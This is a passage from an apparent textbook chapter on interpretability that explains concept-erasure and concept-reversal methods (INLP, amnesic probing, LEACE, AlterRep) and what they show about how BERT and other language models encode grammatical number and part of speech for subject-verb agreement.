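Erasure only removes information, whereas the edit by Giulianelli and colleagues could add information that the model did not have. The researcher removes what a hidden state encodes about a property, and if the model was using that information, it should do worse on a task that requires it.

Agreement suits erasure experiments because a model cannot reliably choose between *is* and *are* without the subject's number. A model that passes an agreement test must use number somewhere, so researchers only have to find out where and in what form. For a property such as part of speech, they must also find out whether the model uses it at all.

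### Removing one direction after another

A linear classifier reads number from a hidden state $h$ by computing $w \cdot h + b$. To make it useless, subtract from $h$ its component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w = \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right) h,$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. Taking the product with $w$ gives

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - \frac{(w \cdot h)(w \cdot w)}{\|w\|^2} = 0.$$

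The score is now $b$ for every sentence, so the classifier always makes the same prediction. The vectors whose dot product with $w$ is zero form the null-space of $w$, and the matrix in brackets maps $h$ to the nearest vector in that space.

For example, let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $w \cdot h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and the projected state is $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with $w$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Training the classifier requires labels, but the edit doesn't use the correct answer for the sentence.

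One projection is often not enough. In the invented states below, the first entry is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, and the second entry encodes whether the noun is animate.

| Noun | Hidden state | After one projection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, animate | (0.2, 0.6) | (−0.16, 0.12) | (0, 0) |
| Plural, inanimate | (1.8, −0.6) | (1.44, −1.08) | (0, 0) |
| Singular, animate | (−1.8, 0.6) | (−1.44, 1.08) | (0, 0) |
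| Singular, inanimate | (−0.2, −0.6) | (0.16, −0.12) | (0, 0) |

The linear classifier that separates plural from singular by the widest margin again has $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting out $w$ makes that classifier useless, but a new one can still get three of the four nouns right by labeling a noun plural only when the first entry is above 1. A second projection removes that information too, but it also removes everything about animacy because the states had only two dimensions.

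Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states;
2. project the states onto its null-space;
3. train a new classifier on the projected states and project again;
4. stop when a new classifier can no longer beat the majority guess.

Each new classifier's direction is provably perpendicular to the earlier ones, so all the steps combine into a single projection. A classifier for a property with many classes has one weight vector per class, so each round can remove as many directions as there are classes.

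When Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. INLP removes the information a linear classifier can use, but it can leave information that a nonlinear classifier can still detect.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, and passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer. They ran INLP until the last classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. In the main version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains its 94% accuracy before any erasure.

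Almost any large edit makes a network worse, so the experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If that does as much damage, the original result isn't evidence that the property matters. The second restores the property by attaching a vector for the correct label to each erased state and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the erasure also removed something else.

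| Property | Directions removed | Majority guess | Probe accuracy | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.44% | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.22% | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.76% | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
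| Named entity | 133 | 86.09% | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 59.25% | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 58.51% | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Without an edit, BERT got 94.12% of words right on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the others.

Coarse part of speech, with 12 classes such as noun and verb, gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by between four and five. Restoring the labels brought accuracy above its original level, as expected, since adding labels and retraining improves even an unerased BERT by three or four points.

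The errors were also those expected of a model that had lost part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment where BERT could not see the word, erasure reduced accuracy on determiners such as *the* from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for example *and* with *rotate*. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

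By contrast, a probe could identify phrase starts from BERT's final state with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the majority class, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. The word-prediction layer apparently doesn't depend on it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the information in earlier layers.

Erasing dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, lowered accuracy from 94% to 7%. This is weak evidence that BERT uses the labels, though it may well do so. INLP removed 738 of the hidden state's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions left an accuracy of only 12.31%, so about five points of the drop could be specific to dependency labels. When the word was masked, accuracy was 4.67% with either kind of removal. Restoring the labels in the unmasked version brought accuracy back only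 to 73.78%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for word prediction. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in the table is −0.09, but with only six data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The drop is also a poor measure of importance here, because it was larger whenever more directions were removed. Measuring importance as the extra damage compared with removing random directions gives a correlation of 0.58 for the same six properties, which is also far from statistically significant. The phrase-start result is a better argument against inferring from probe accuracy that a model uses a property, because it is a clear counterexample.

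### Where BERT uses grammatical number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied the method to agreement, using the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues with the verb masked. They trained separate INLP projections on nouns, visible verbs and masked verbs, because BERT might encode number differently in each.

Linear probes decoded number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs in every layer. At the masked verb, number was absent at first, since the mask is the same for every verb, and became decodable over the first seven layers. But the probes for nouns and visible verbs used different directions. These were roughly opposite in the lower layers, so a probe trained on verbs consistently predicted the wrong number for nouns, and nearly perpendicular in the upper layers. Lasri and colleagues suggest that the opposite directions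 may be due to words like *hit*, which can be a singular noun or a plural verb. The final *-s* could also contribute, because it usually marks a plural noun but a singular verb.

Erasure showed that this difference affects BERT's predictions. The table gives the drop in agreement accuracy, in percentage points, after applying the projection trained on nouns at the subject and the projection trained on masked verbs at the masked verb. Layer 0 is the word vector before BERT adds any context.

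| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Erasing number at the noun lowered BERT's accuracy up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy from layer 9 on. BERT normally gets nearly all of these sentences right, and always answering "singular" would score about 68%, so a drop of about 30 points brings it close to that baseline. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point, except at layer 0, where the drop was six points at the noun and three at the verb.

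Lasri and colleagues then swapped the projections, removing the verb directions from the noun and the noun directions from the masked verb. Neither change harmed number agreement, which is good evidence that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. The swap is also a stricter control than removing random directions, because it removes directions that BERT does use, but for the other kind of word.

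Erasing number at the noun in layers 7 and 8 lowered accuracy by only nine and four points, respectively. Erasing it at the masked verb in those layers did not lower accuracy, although a probe could already decode number there. BERT must have encoded number somewhere else too. It could have passed to other words in the sentence, and from them back to the masked verb in a later layer.

Lasri and colleagues tested this by blocking attention. When they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most, and blocking it in layers 6 to 10 alone had nearly the full effect. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, and the effect was largest in layers 2 to 8. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect in either case. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through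 other words.

The second cut is much less selective than erasure because it hides everything about the noun from the other words, including its meaning and perhaps the fact that it is the subject. A loss of 40 points would take BERT below the score for always answering "singular", so it was probably missing more than number, or making the verb agree with another noun. The cut shows that indirect routes matter, but the size of the loss doesn't measure how much information about number travels along them.

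### Features that correlate with number

INLP removed between 17 and 70 directions from the nouns, depending on the layer, to erase a property with only two values. Some of those directions probably encoded other things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns in its section on amnesic probing that an imperfect erasure can leave some of the property behind or affect other concepts, and that either problem makes it harder to tell what caused the change in output.

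Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain why this happens even under ideal conditions. In the invented states above, the first entry alone separates plural from singular perfectly, and animacy is unrelated to number overall. The classifier still gave animacy the larger weight because the two nouns hardest to tell apart by the first entry, at 0.2 and −0.2, were an animate plural and an inanimate singular. Using animacy as well moved them further from the boundary, widening the margin from 0.2 to 0.6. Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to maximise its margin will use a second feature whenever that feature predicts the property among the hardest examples, even if it adds nothing to accuracy.

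This can produce a false positive. A model might choose between *who* and *which* using only the second entry. It never uses number, but two rounds of INLP for number would reduce it to guessing. Removing a few random directions from a large state would hardly affect animacy, so the random control would not reveal the mistake. Adding the number label back would reveal it, because the label can't restore animacy and the model would still be guessing.

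Kumar and colleagues confirmed the effect in trained networks. They trained one classifier to judge whether a sentence contradicts another, using data in which the presence of negation words like *never* did not vary, so the classifier had no reason to use negation. They then erased negation with repeated rounds of INLP. This reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, but not when they were uncorrelated. The experiments show that erasing a property can ruin a classifier's performance even when it had no reason to use that property, but they don't establish how much of the drop in BERT came from this.

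The objection is less serious for agreement than for part of speech, because BERT cannot solve the agreement task without number. It is still possible, as Harding suggests, that the edit removed information about which noun is the subject. The swapped projections make this less likely but don't rule it out, because information about the subject could also take different forms at nouns and verbs.

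### Erasing with the class averages

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced INLP's trained classifiers with a single projection along the difference between the average states of the two classes. On the gender data, this mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

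Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why erasure should target the class averages. If every class has the same average state, and only then, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant answer. A linear score averaged over all plural states equals the score of the average plural state, so for the usual convex losses, replacing every state with its class average can only lower the classifier's loss or leave it unchanged. If the averages are identical, the classifier then gives every state the same score, which is a constant answer.

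Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, write $\delta$ for the difference between their averages, $\mu$ for the overall average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

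$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction estimates how far the state lies toward plural, allowing for correlations between its entries. The formula subtracts that multiple of $\delta$ in one step, so it needs no stopping rule.

In the invented example, the average plural state is $(1, 0)$ and the average singular state is $(-1, 0)$, so $\delta = (2, 0)$. The fraction is 0.5 for both plural nouns and −0.5 for both singular ones, so LEACE subtracts 1 from the first entry of each plural state and adds 1 to that of each singular state. Both animate nouns end up at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and both inanimate ones at $(0.8, -0.6)$, which removes number and preserves animacy. Mean projection also succeeds here by setting the first entry to zero, but its average squared change is 1.64, compared with 1 for LEACE.

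### Amnesic probing with better erasers

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on coarse part of speech in BERT, erasing it from one layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the states, the number of independent directions in them, by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, where it was mild until layer 8. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 to be the most important for visible words, after subtracting the effect of random removal. The peak at layer 6 therefore probably came from INLP removing information other than part of speech.

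Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, re-ran the full procedure, including both controls, for three of the six properties. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.12% without an edit. Each cell shows the accuracy after erasing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

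| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.60% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasing dependency labels or fine part of speech, so those results are not evidence about either property. INLP's results also varied between studies. For fine part of speech, it removed 765 directions in this study and 585 in the original, and accuracy after random removal was 4.86% in this study and 56.47% in the original. With LEACE and mean projection, random removal did little damage, while erasing the property always did damage.

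The better erasers support the original conclusion that BERT uses these three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study but by only four with LEACE, and the drop from erasing dependency labels shrank from 87 points to seven. The estimate still depends on the method, since mean projection lowered accuracy by seven points for coarse part of speech and 15 for dependency labels. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels after using either of these methods, accuracy recovered almost fully, to about 97%. After INLP, restoring dependency labels brought accuracy only to 87%. The figures come from a single run, although trial runs gave similar results.

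Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original result is less vulnerable to the criticism of INLP, however, because removing too much information tends to exaggerate a property's importance, and that test gave no evidence that phrase boundaries mattered.

### A single direction for number

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) used LEACE on number itself in GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They again used Linzen and colleagues' sentences. LEACE finds a single direction for a property with two values. They applied LEACE to the state from which the model predicts the next word and measured the effect on the model's own probabilities for singular and plural verbs, so the score did not depend on a second probe.

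Guerner and colleagues also had to deal with features that correlate with number. If a language model used *walk* only in the plural and *go* only in the singular, the choice of verb would reveal its number, and no eraser could remove every clue to number without also removing the choice of verb. The researchers broke such correlations by combining the number component of one context with the remaining components of another. They then measured how much the remaining components revealed about number when the number component no longer matched them.

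Removing this one direction eliminated about 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2, but left nearly all other information about the next word intact. The direction alone preserved only a little over half of the number information. The rest may be encoded nonlinearly, or LEACE may have found a slightly wrong direction because of correlated features. Guerner and colleagues could not tell which. This direction lies at the last step before the verb, so the caution about Schiffman's axis applies here too.

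### What survives a linear eraser

LEACE is not guaranteed to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the erased property. Number can be read perfectly from units B and C, described earlier, but only by combining them. Each unit averages zero after both singular and plural subjects, so LEACE would leave them unchanged. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example where a curved boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE. In practice, much of the information can remain. In one test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a probe identified the erased property 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% afterwards, where chance was 50%. Two nonlinear erasers reduced the probe's accuracy to about 54%, while accuracy on the main task fell from 75.8% to 73.9%.

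Nonlinear traces left by the erasure matter most when many layers follow, because those layers can turn the traces back into a linear encoding. Elazar and colleagues saw something like this when they erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. When the input words were unmasked, new probes in later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If erasing a property has little effect on the output, the model may therefore still use that property, having recovered it in later layers.

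Belrose and colleagues responded by erasing part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the erased states to the second, fitted LEACE again, and so on. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its frequency alone, so losing part of speech can't fully explain the increase. The later layers probably also failed because they were receiving unfamiliar states.

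*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) checked for such side effects after scrubbing syntactic features from models that translate sentences or convert them into logical form. Accuracy at translating single content words, which requires no syntax, fell only slightly. This control is useful because it tests whether specific information that should survive is still there, while the random control tests only for general damage.

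LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit it, taken as a whole. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) showed with image models that an erased property can remain linearly readable within a subgroup. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They proved that when two binary properties are associated, an eraser that hides the first both overall and within each value of the second also destroys the linear information about the second.

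If every agreement sentence contains an attractor, a second noun whose number differs from the subject's, then an eraser that makes the average hidden states equal for singular and plural subjects also makes them equal for plural and singular second nouns. A drop in accuracy could not show which noun's number the eraser had removed. An eraser can separate the two only if the nouns' numbers vary independently across sentences.

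## Reversing a feature instead of erasing it

Reversing the subject's number is a stricter test than erasing it. Erasure should leave a model guessing between *is* and *are*, but many other kinds of damage can have the same effect. If an edit changes the model's representation of *keys* from plural to singular and alters nothing else, the model should choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, about as confidently as it chose the right one before.

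To test this prediction, researchers need sentences where the second noun matches the subject in number and others where it differs. The table gives the expected accuracy in some idealised cases.

| Subject's number after the edit | Second noun matches the subject | Second noun is an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Gone, and the model guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Gone, and the model follows the second noun | 100% | 0% |
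| Reversed | 0% | 0% |

With attractor sentences alone, the last two rows would look the same.

### Pushing a state across the boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a reversal method called AlterRep. INLP's $m$ classifiers have perpendicular directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$. If each direction has length 1, any hidden state splits into a feature part, which lies along these directions, and a remainder $h_N$, which is what INLP would leave after erasure:

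$$h = h_N + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i.$$

AlterRep keeps the remainder and changes the feature part. To force the negative class, it flips the sign of every component with a positive score, leaves the signs of the others alone, and multiplies them all by a strength $\alpha$. To force the positive class, it does the opposite. Absolute values give a compact way to write both edits:

$$h^- = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^+ = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

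Because the directions are perpendicular to each other and to $h_N$, the new score of classifier $j$ is

$$w_j \cdot h^- = -\alpha\, |w_j \cdot h|.$$

The new score is negative unless the old score was exactly zero. All $m$ classifiers therefore assign the edited state to the negative class, provided they classify by the sign of the score and have no added constant. With $\alpha = 0$, the method reduces to erasure.

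In the earlier projection example, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the score was 2 and the remainder $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the feature part is $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$. Forcing the negative class with $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$h^- = (0.8, -0.6) - (1.2, 1.6) = (-0.4, -2.2),$$

which is the mirror image of $h$. Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, which gives

$$h^- = (0.8, -0.6) - 4 \times (1.2, 1.6) = (-4.0, -7.0).$$

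The mirror image lies 4 units from the original state, and the second result lies 10 units away. The original state is only 2.2 units long, so a 10-unit step may take it outside the range the model normally produces.

The edit leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged, but it can still change other properties, because INLP's directions can mix features. In the invented states used earlier to illustrate INLP, the first entry was number and the second was animacy, and the classifier for number had this same direction $w$. A plural animate noun could be $(2, 1)$, and its mirror image $(-0.4, -2.2)$ would be weakly singular and strongly inanimate. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) raises this objection to edits of hidden states in general. Researchers often can't be sure they have changed only the intended property, so they need to be cautious about any causal conclusion.

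Canby and colleagues compared AlterRep with erasure by using both to edit the subject's number in BERT's final layer, with the same INLP classifiers. They scored each edit from 0 to 1 by how close a separate probe's output came to the intended result, which was the opposite number after reversal and an even split between singular and plural after erasure. Reversal scored 1.00 and erasure 0.33. The two methods preserved the other noun's number about equally well (0.72 and 0.78). At most strengths of reversal, BERT's agreement accuracy fell from 98.6% to almost zero.

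Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because the erased state doesn't match any real sentence. Reversing the number of *boy* should produce a state like the one for *boys*, but English has no version of *boy* without a number. This mismatch also makes the comparison of probe scores somewhat unfair, since a probe trained on ordinary states can't be expected to give an even split for a state unlike any it was trained on. The collapse in BERT's own accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the second probe.

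### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In their own experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues reversed a feature of sentence structure instead of number. Consider

> The skater the officers love [blank] happy.

The blank lies outside the relative clause *the officers love*, so the verb should agree with *skater*. If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose between the nouns, an edit that marks the blank as inside the clause should make BERT assign a higher probability to *are*, which agrees with *officers*, than to *is*.

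To find the directions that encode this feature, they generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, such as *the conspiracy that the employee welcomed* and *the employee that welcomed the conspiracy*. The classifiers had to distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The same words appeared both inside and outside, so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising words. For example, *book* is inside a relative clause in *my cousin that liked the book hated movies* but not in *my cousin liked the book and hated movies*.

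All verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense. A form like *liked* is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to encode verb agreement. *Was*, which appears in one of the five clause types, is an exception. Without this precaution, an edit to the clause boundary might have changed the verb directly.

Ravfogel and colleagues took eight directions for each clause type and edited the state at the blank, one layer at a time. They tested BERT on 1,750 sentences per construction, based on Marvin and Linzen's templates. The verb was always *is* or *are*, and the measure was the probability of error:

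$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong form})}{P(\text{wrong form}) + P(\text{right form})}.$$

They set out three predictions for a model that follows English grammar:

1. When the two nouns differ in number, marking the blank as inside the clause raises the probability of error, and marking it as outside lowers it.
2. Neither edit has an effect when the nouns match, or when the sentence has no relative clause.
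3. If BERT represents all relative clauses in the same way, directions learned from one type also work on the others.

The results for the standard 12-layer BERT partly matched the first prediction. Before any edit, the average probability of error in attractor sentences was 8%. Marking the blank as inside the clause raised this probability in layers 5 to 8, with the largest increase, 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Marking the blank as outside the clause lowered it slightly, with the largest decrease, 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars overlapped with those for the unedited model.

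Ravfogel and colleagues point out that an error rate of 8% leaves little room for improvement. Among the sentences where BERT originally chose the wrong verb, the second edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points, again in layer 6. BERT switched to the right verb in up to 30% of these sentences.

The second prediction held, with no significant change in the sentences where they expected none. This rules out general damage to BERT's handling of number, which would have caused errors in those sentences too. Edits along ten sets of random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

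It is harder to rule out that the edit only blurred BERT's information about which noun is the subject, because that would also raise errors only when the nouns differ. The best evidence against this explanation is that the opposite edit lowered errors, but the drop was clearest in sentences selected because BERT got them wrong. In those sentences, any edit that makes the model less certain lowers the probability of error.

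The two edits also differ in size. If the blank starts with a score of −2, meaning outside the clause, then with $\alpha = 4$ the first edit moves it 10 units, to +8, and the second moves it 6 units, to −8. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect which noun BERT makes the verb agree with, but weaker evidence that they do so in the way the grammar predicts.

The third prediction partly held. Directions learned from one type of relative clause changed agreement in sentences with another type, but less strongly. BERT's representation of clause boundaries therefore seems partly shared across types and partly specific to each. The edits had no significant effect on *the bankers knew the officer [blank] nice*, which contains an embedded clause but no relative clause, so the shared part doesn't seem to cover embedded clauses in general.

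*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studies the same question for seven constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, including relative clauses and questions. It uses subject-verb agreement as a comparison, on the hypothesis that agreement relies on a different mechanism.

A linear classifier classified words as inside or outside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the input vectors. But only edits in the middle layers changed agreement as predicted, so the classifier's accuracy at a layer did not predict whether changing the feature there would affect the verb.

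In the 24-layer BERT, the effective edits were also in the middle layers, 12 to 17. In smaller models, random edits had larger effects, perhaps because eight directions are a larger share of the state (6% of a 128-number state, versus 1% in the standard model). Three of the four smaller models still had at least one layer where the main edit raised errors more than random edits did. The exception was the smallest, which has only two layers.

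Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the feature may still be used in layers where the edit had no effect. AlterRep finds and changes only linear encodings, and the later layers are nonlinear, so they may use the feature in a form that the method misses. Very strong edits also raised errors in the control sentences, with $\alpha = 8$ and to a lesser extent with 6.

### Reversing number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, applied the idea to number itself. They used INLP to find eight directions $b_1, \dots, b_8$ that separate singular from plural subjects, training each probe on 4,000 hidden states at the subject. Their edit is

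$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j.$$

The formula multiplies each component by $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ erases the feature and $\alpha = 2$ gives its mirror image. Values of 2, 3 and 5 all produced the same pattern, with the largest effects at 5, which multiplies each component by −4. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the formula reverses the sign of each component, while AlterRep forces all the components into one class. The table shows the difference for a state with two feature directions.

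| Edit | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −0.5 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 |
| AlterRep, negative class, $\alpha = 4$ | −8 | −2 |
| AlterRep, positive class, $\alpha = 4$ | 8 | 2 |
| Hao and Linzen, $\alpha = 5$ | −8 | 2 |

The test sentences came from the AlterRep study and had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in *the author that the teachers admire is happy*. Before the edit, BERT chose correctly between *is* and *are* 91.7% of the time. When Hao and Linzen edited every word's state in layer 8, the model chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time.

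Neither guessing nor following the nearer noun can easily explain this result. Editing every word reverses the grammatical number of both *author* and *teachers*. A model that followed *teachers* would then correctly choose *is*, and would err only when the two nouns originally had the same number. If that were true of half the sentences, its error rate would be 50%. The 84.6% error rate therefore suggests that BERT was mostly following the subject's reversed number.

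Editing only the subject in layer 8 reduced accuracy to 57.5%, averaged over two kinds of sentence. In one kind, such as *the author that the teachers admire is happy*, only *author* reveals the subject's number. In these sentences, editing the subject alone in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. This is the clearest result in the study because editing one noun was enough to reverse the verb's number.

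In *the author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* also shows that *author* is singular. Editing the subject alone had no effect in this case, and neither did editing both *author* and *admires*. Hao and Linzen conclude that when a sentence has a second cue, BERT spreads the subject's number across other words. The edit may also have failed to change the number encoded in *admires*, because the directions used for the edit came from nouns, and BERT encodes number differently in verbs.

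In layers 10 to 12, edits along the directions learned from the subject had no effect, even when applied to every word. Hao and Linzen then learned new directions from the states at the main verb and edited the state at the masked verb instead. In layer 12, this lowered accuracy to 7.6%. They found similar results in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

They also checked for side effects by editing words other than nouns and verbs and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting words. Editing along the number directions did not change perplexity, while editing along eight random directions multiplied it by 53 on average. The number directions therefore seem to carry little information that BERT needs to predict these words. But this check excluded nouns, where a direction that mixes number with animacy would do the most harm.

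### Comparison with the erasure results

Lasri and colleagues also found in their erasure study that the subject's number reaches the masked verb partly through other words. Hao and Linzen's layer 8 result directly supports this, since editing every word had a much larger effect than editing the subject alone. Their edit only multiplies what is already in a word's state, so the other words' states must have encoded the subject's number at least partly along the same directions as the subject's state.

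In layer 8, erasing number at the subject lowered BERT's score by only four points, while reversing it lowered the score by 34. The sentences may explain part of the difference, since Lasri and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which often contains other cues to number. The strength of the edit probably matters too. Suppose three words each add 1 to BERT's preference for *are*. Erasing one of these contributions leaves 2, and reversing its sign leaves 1, so BERT still prefers *are* in both cases. Multiplying it by −4 gives $1 + 1 - 4 = -2$, and BERT switches to *is*. A strong reversal can therefore change BERT's choice of verb even when the edited copy of the information normally plays a minor role.

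Schiffman found a clear case of this disagreement on another task, predicting *Mary* after *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. In six models, reflecting 7 to 21 directions at the last word reversed the choice of name almost perfectly. Removing the same directions left the choice mostly intact, with AUCs of 0.80 to 1. The information was apparently stored elsewhere in the models too, but it wasn't enough to override a reversed copy.

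Reversal alone doesn't establish the claim in Hao and Linzen's title that linear encodings *determine* the verb, because it shows what the directions can do when amplified. The evidence is strongest for the subject in layers 0 to 6, where erasing number also lowers BERT's score by 22 to 32 points. Hao and Linzen's large effects aren't comparable with the small ones in the AlterRep study, which changed a different feature at a single word. They nevertheless contrast the two, and take the small effects to mean that linear encodings played only a minor role in that study.

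### If only the plural has a mark

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) suggest that the models they studied mark plural nouns and treat the absence of a mark as singular. The reversal methods described so far assume instead that singular and plural are opposite values. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied Pythia-70M, a small transformer, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The "singular" features were less effective. They found similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

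In such a model, erasing the plural *is* reversing it. Suppose plural subjects have a score of 2 along some direction and singular subjects a score of 0:

| Edit | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Set the score to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Reflect around zero | −2 | 0 |
| Reflect around the average, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Setting the score to zero would make the model choose *is* for every sentence. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%, the same as guessing, so results would have to be reported separately for singular and plural subjects to tell the two apart. Reflecting the score around zero, as AlterRep and Hao and Linzen do, would leave singular subjects unchanged. Only reflecting it around the average, as Schiffman does, would swap singular and plural.

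A purely one-sided code of this kind doesn't fit Hao and Linzen's results for BERT. If half their subjects were singular, reversing only the plural ones could not have pushed the error rate much above 50%, but it reached 84.6%. The erasure results are less clear. Erasing number at the noun lowered BERT's accuracy only to about the score for always answering "singular", not to the 50% expected from random guessing. BERT may have treated the erased nouns as singular, or it may have defaulted to the more common verb form.

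## Finding the single LSTM units that carry number

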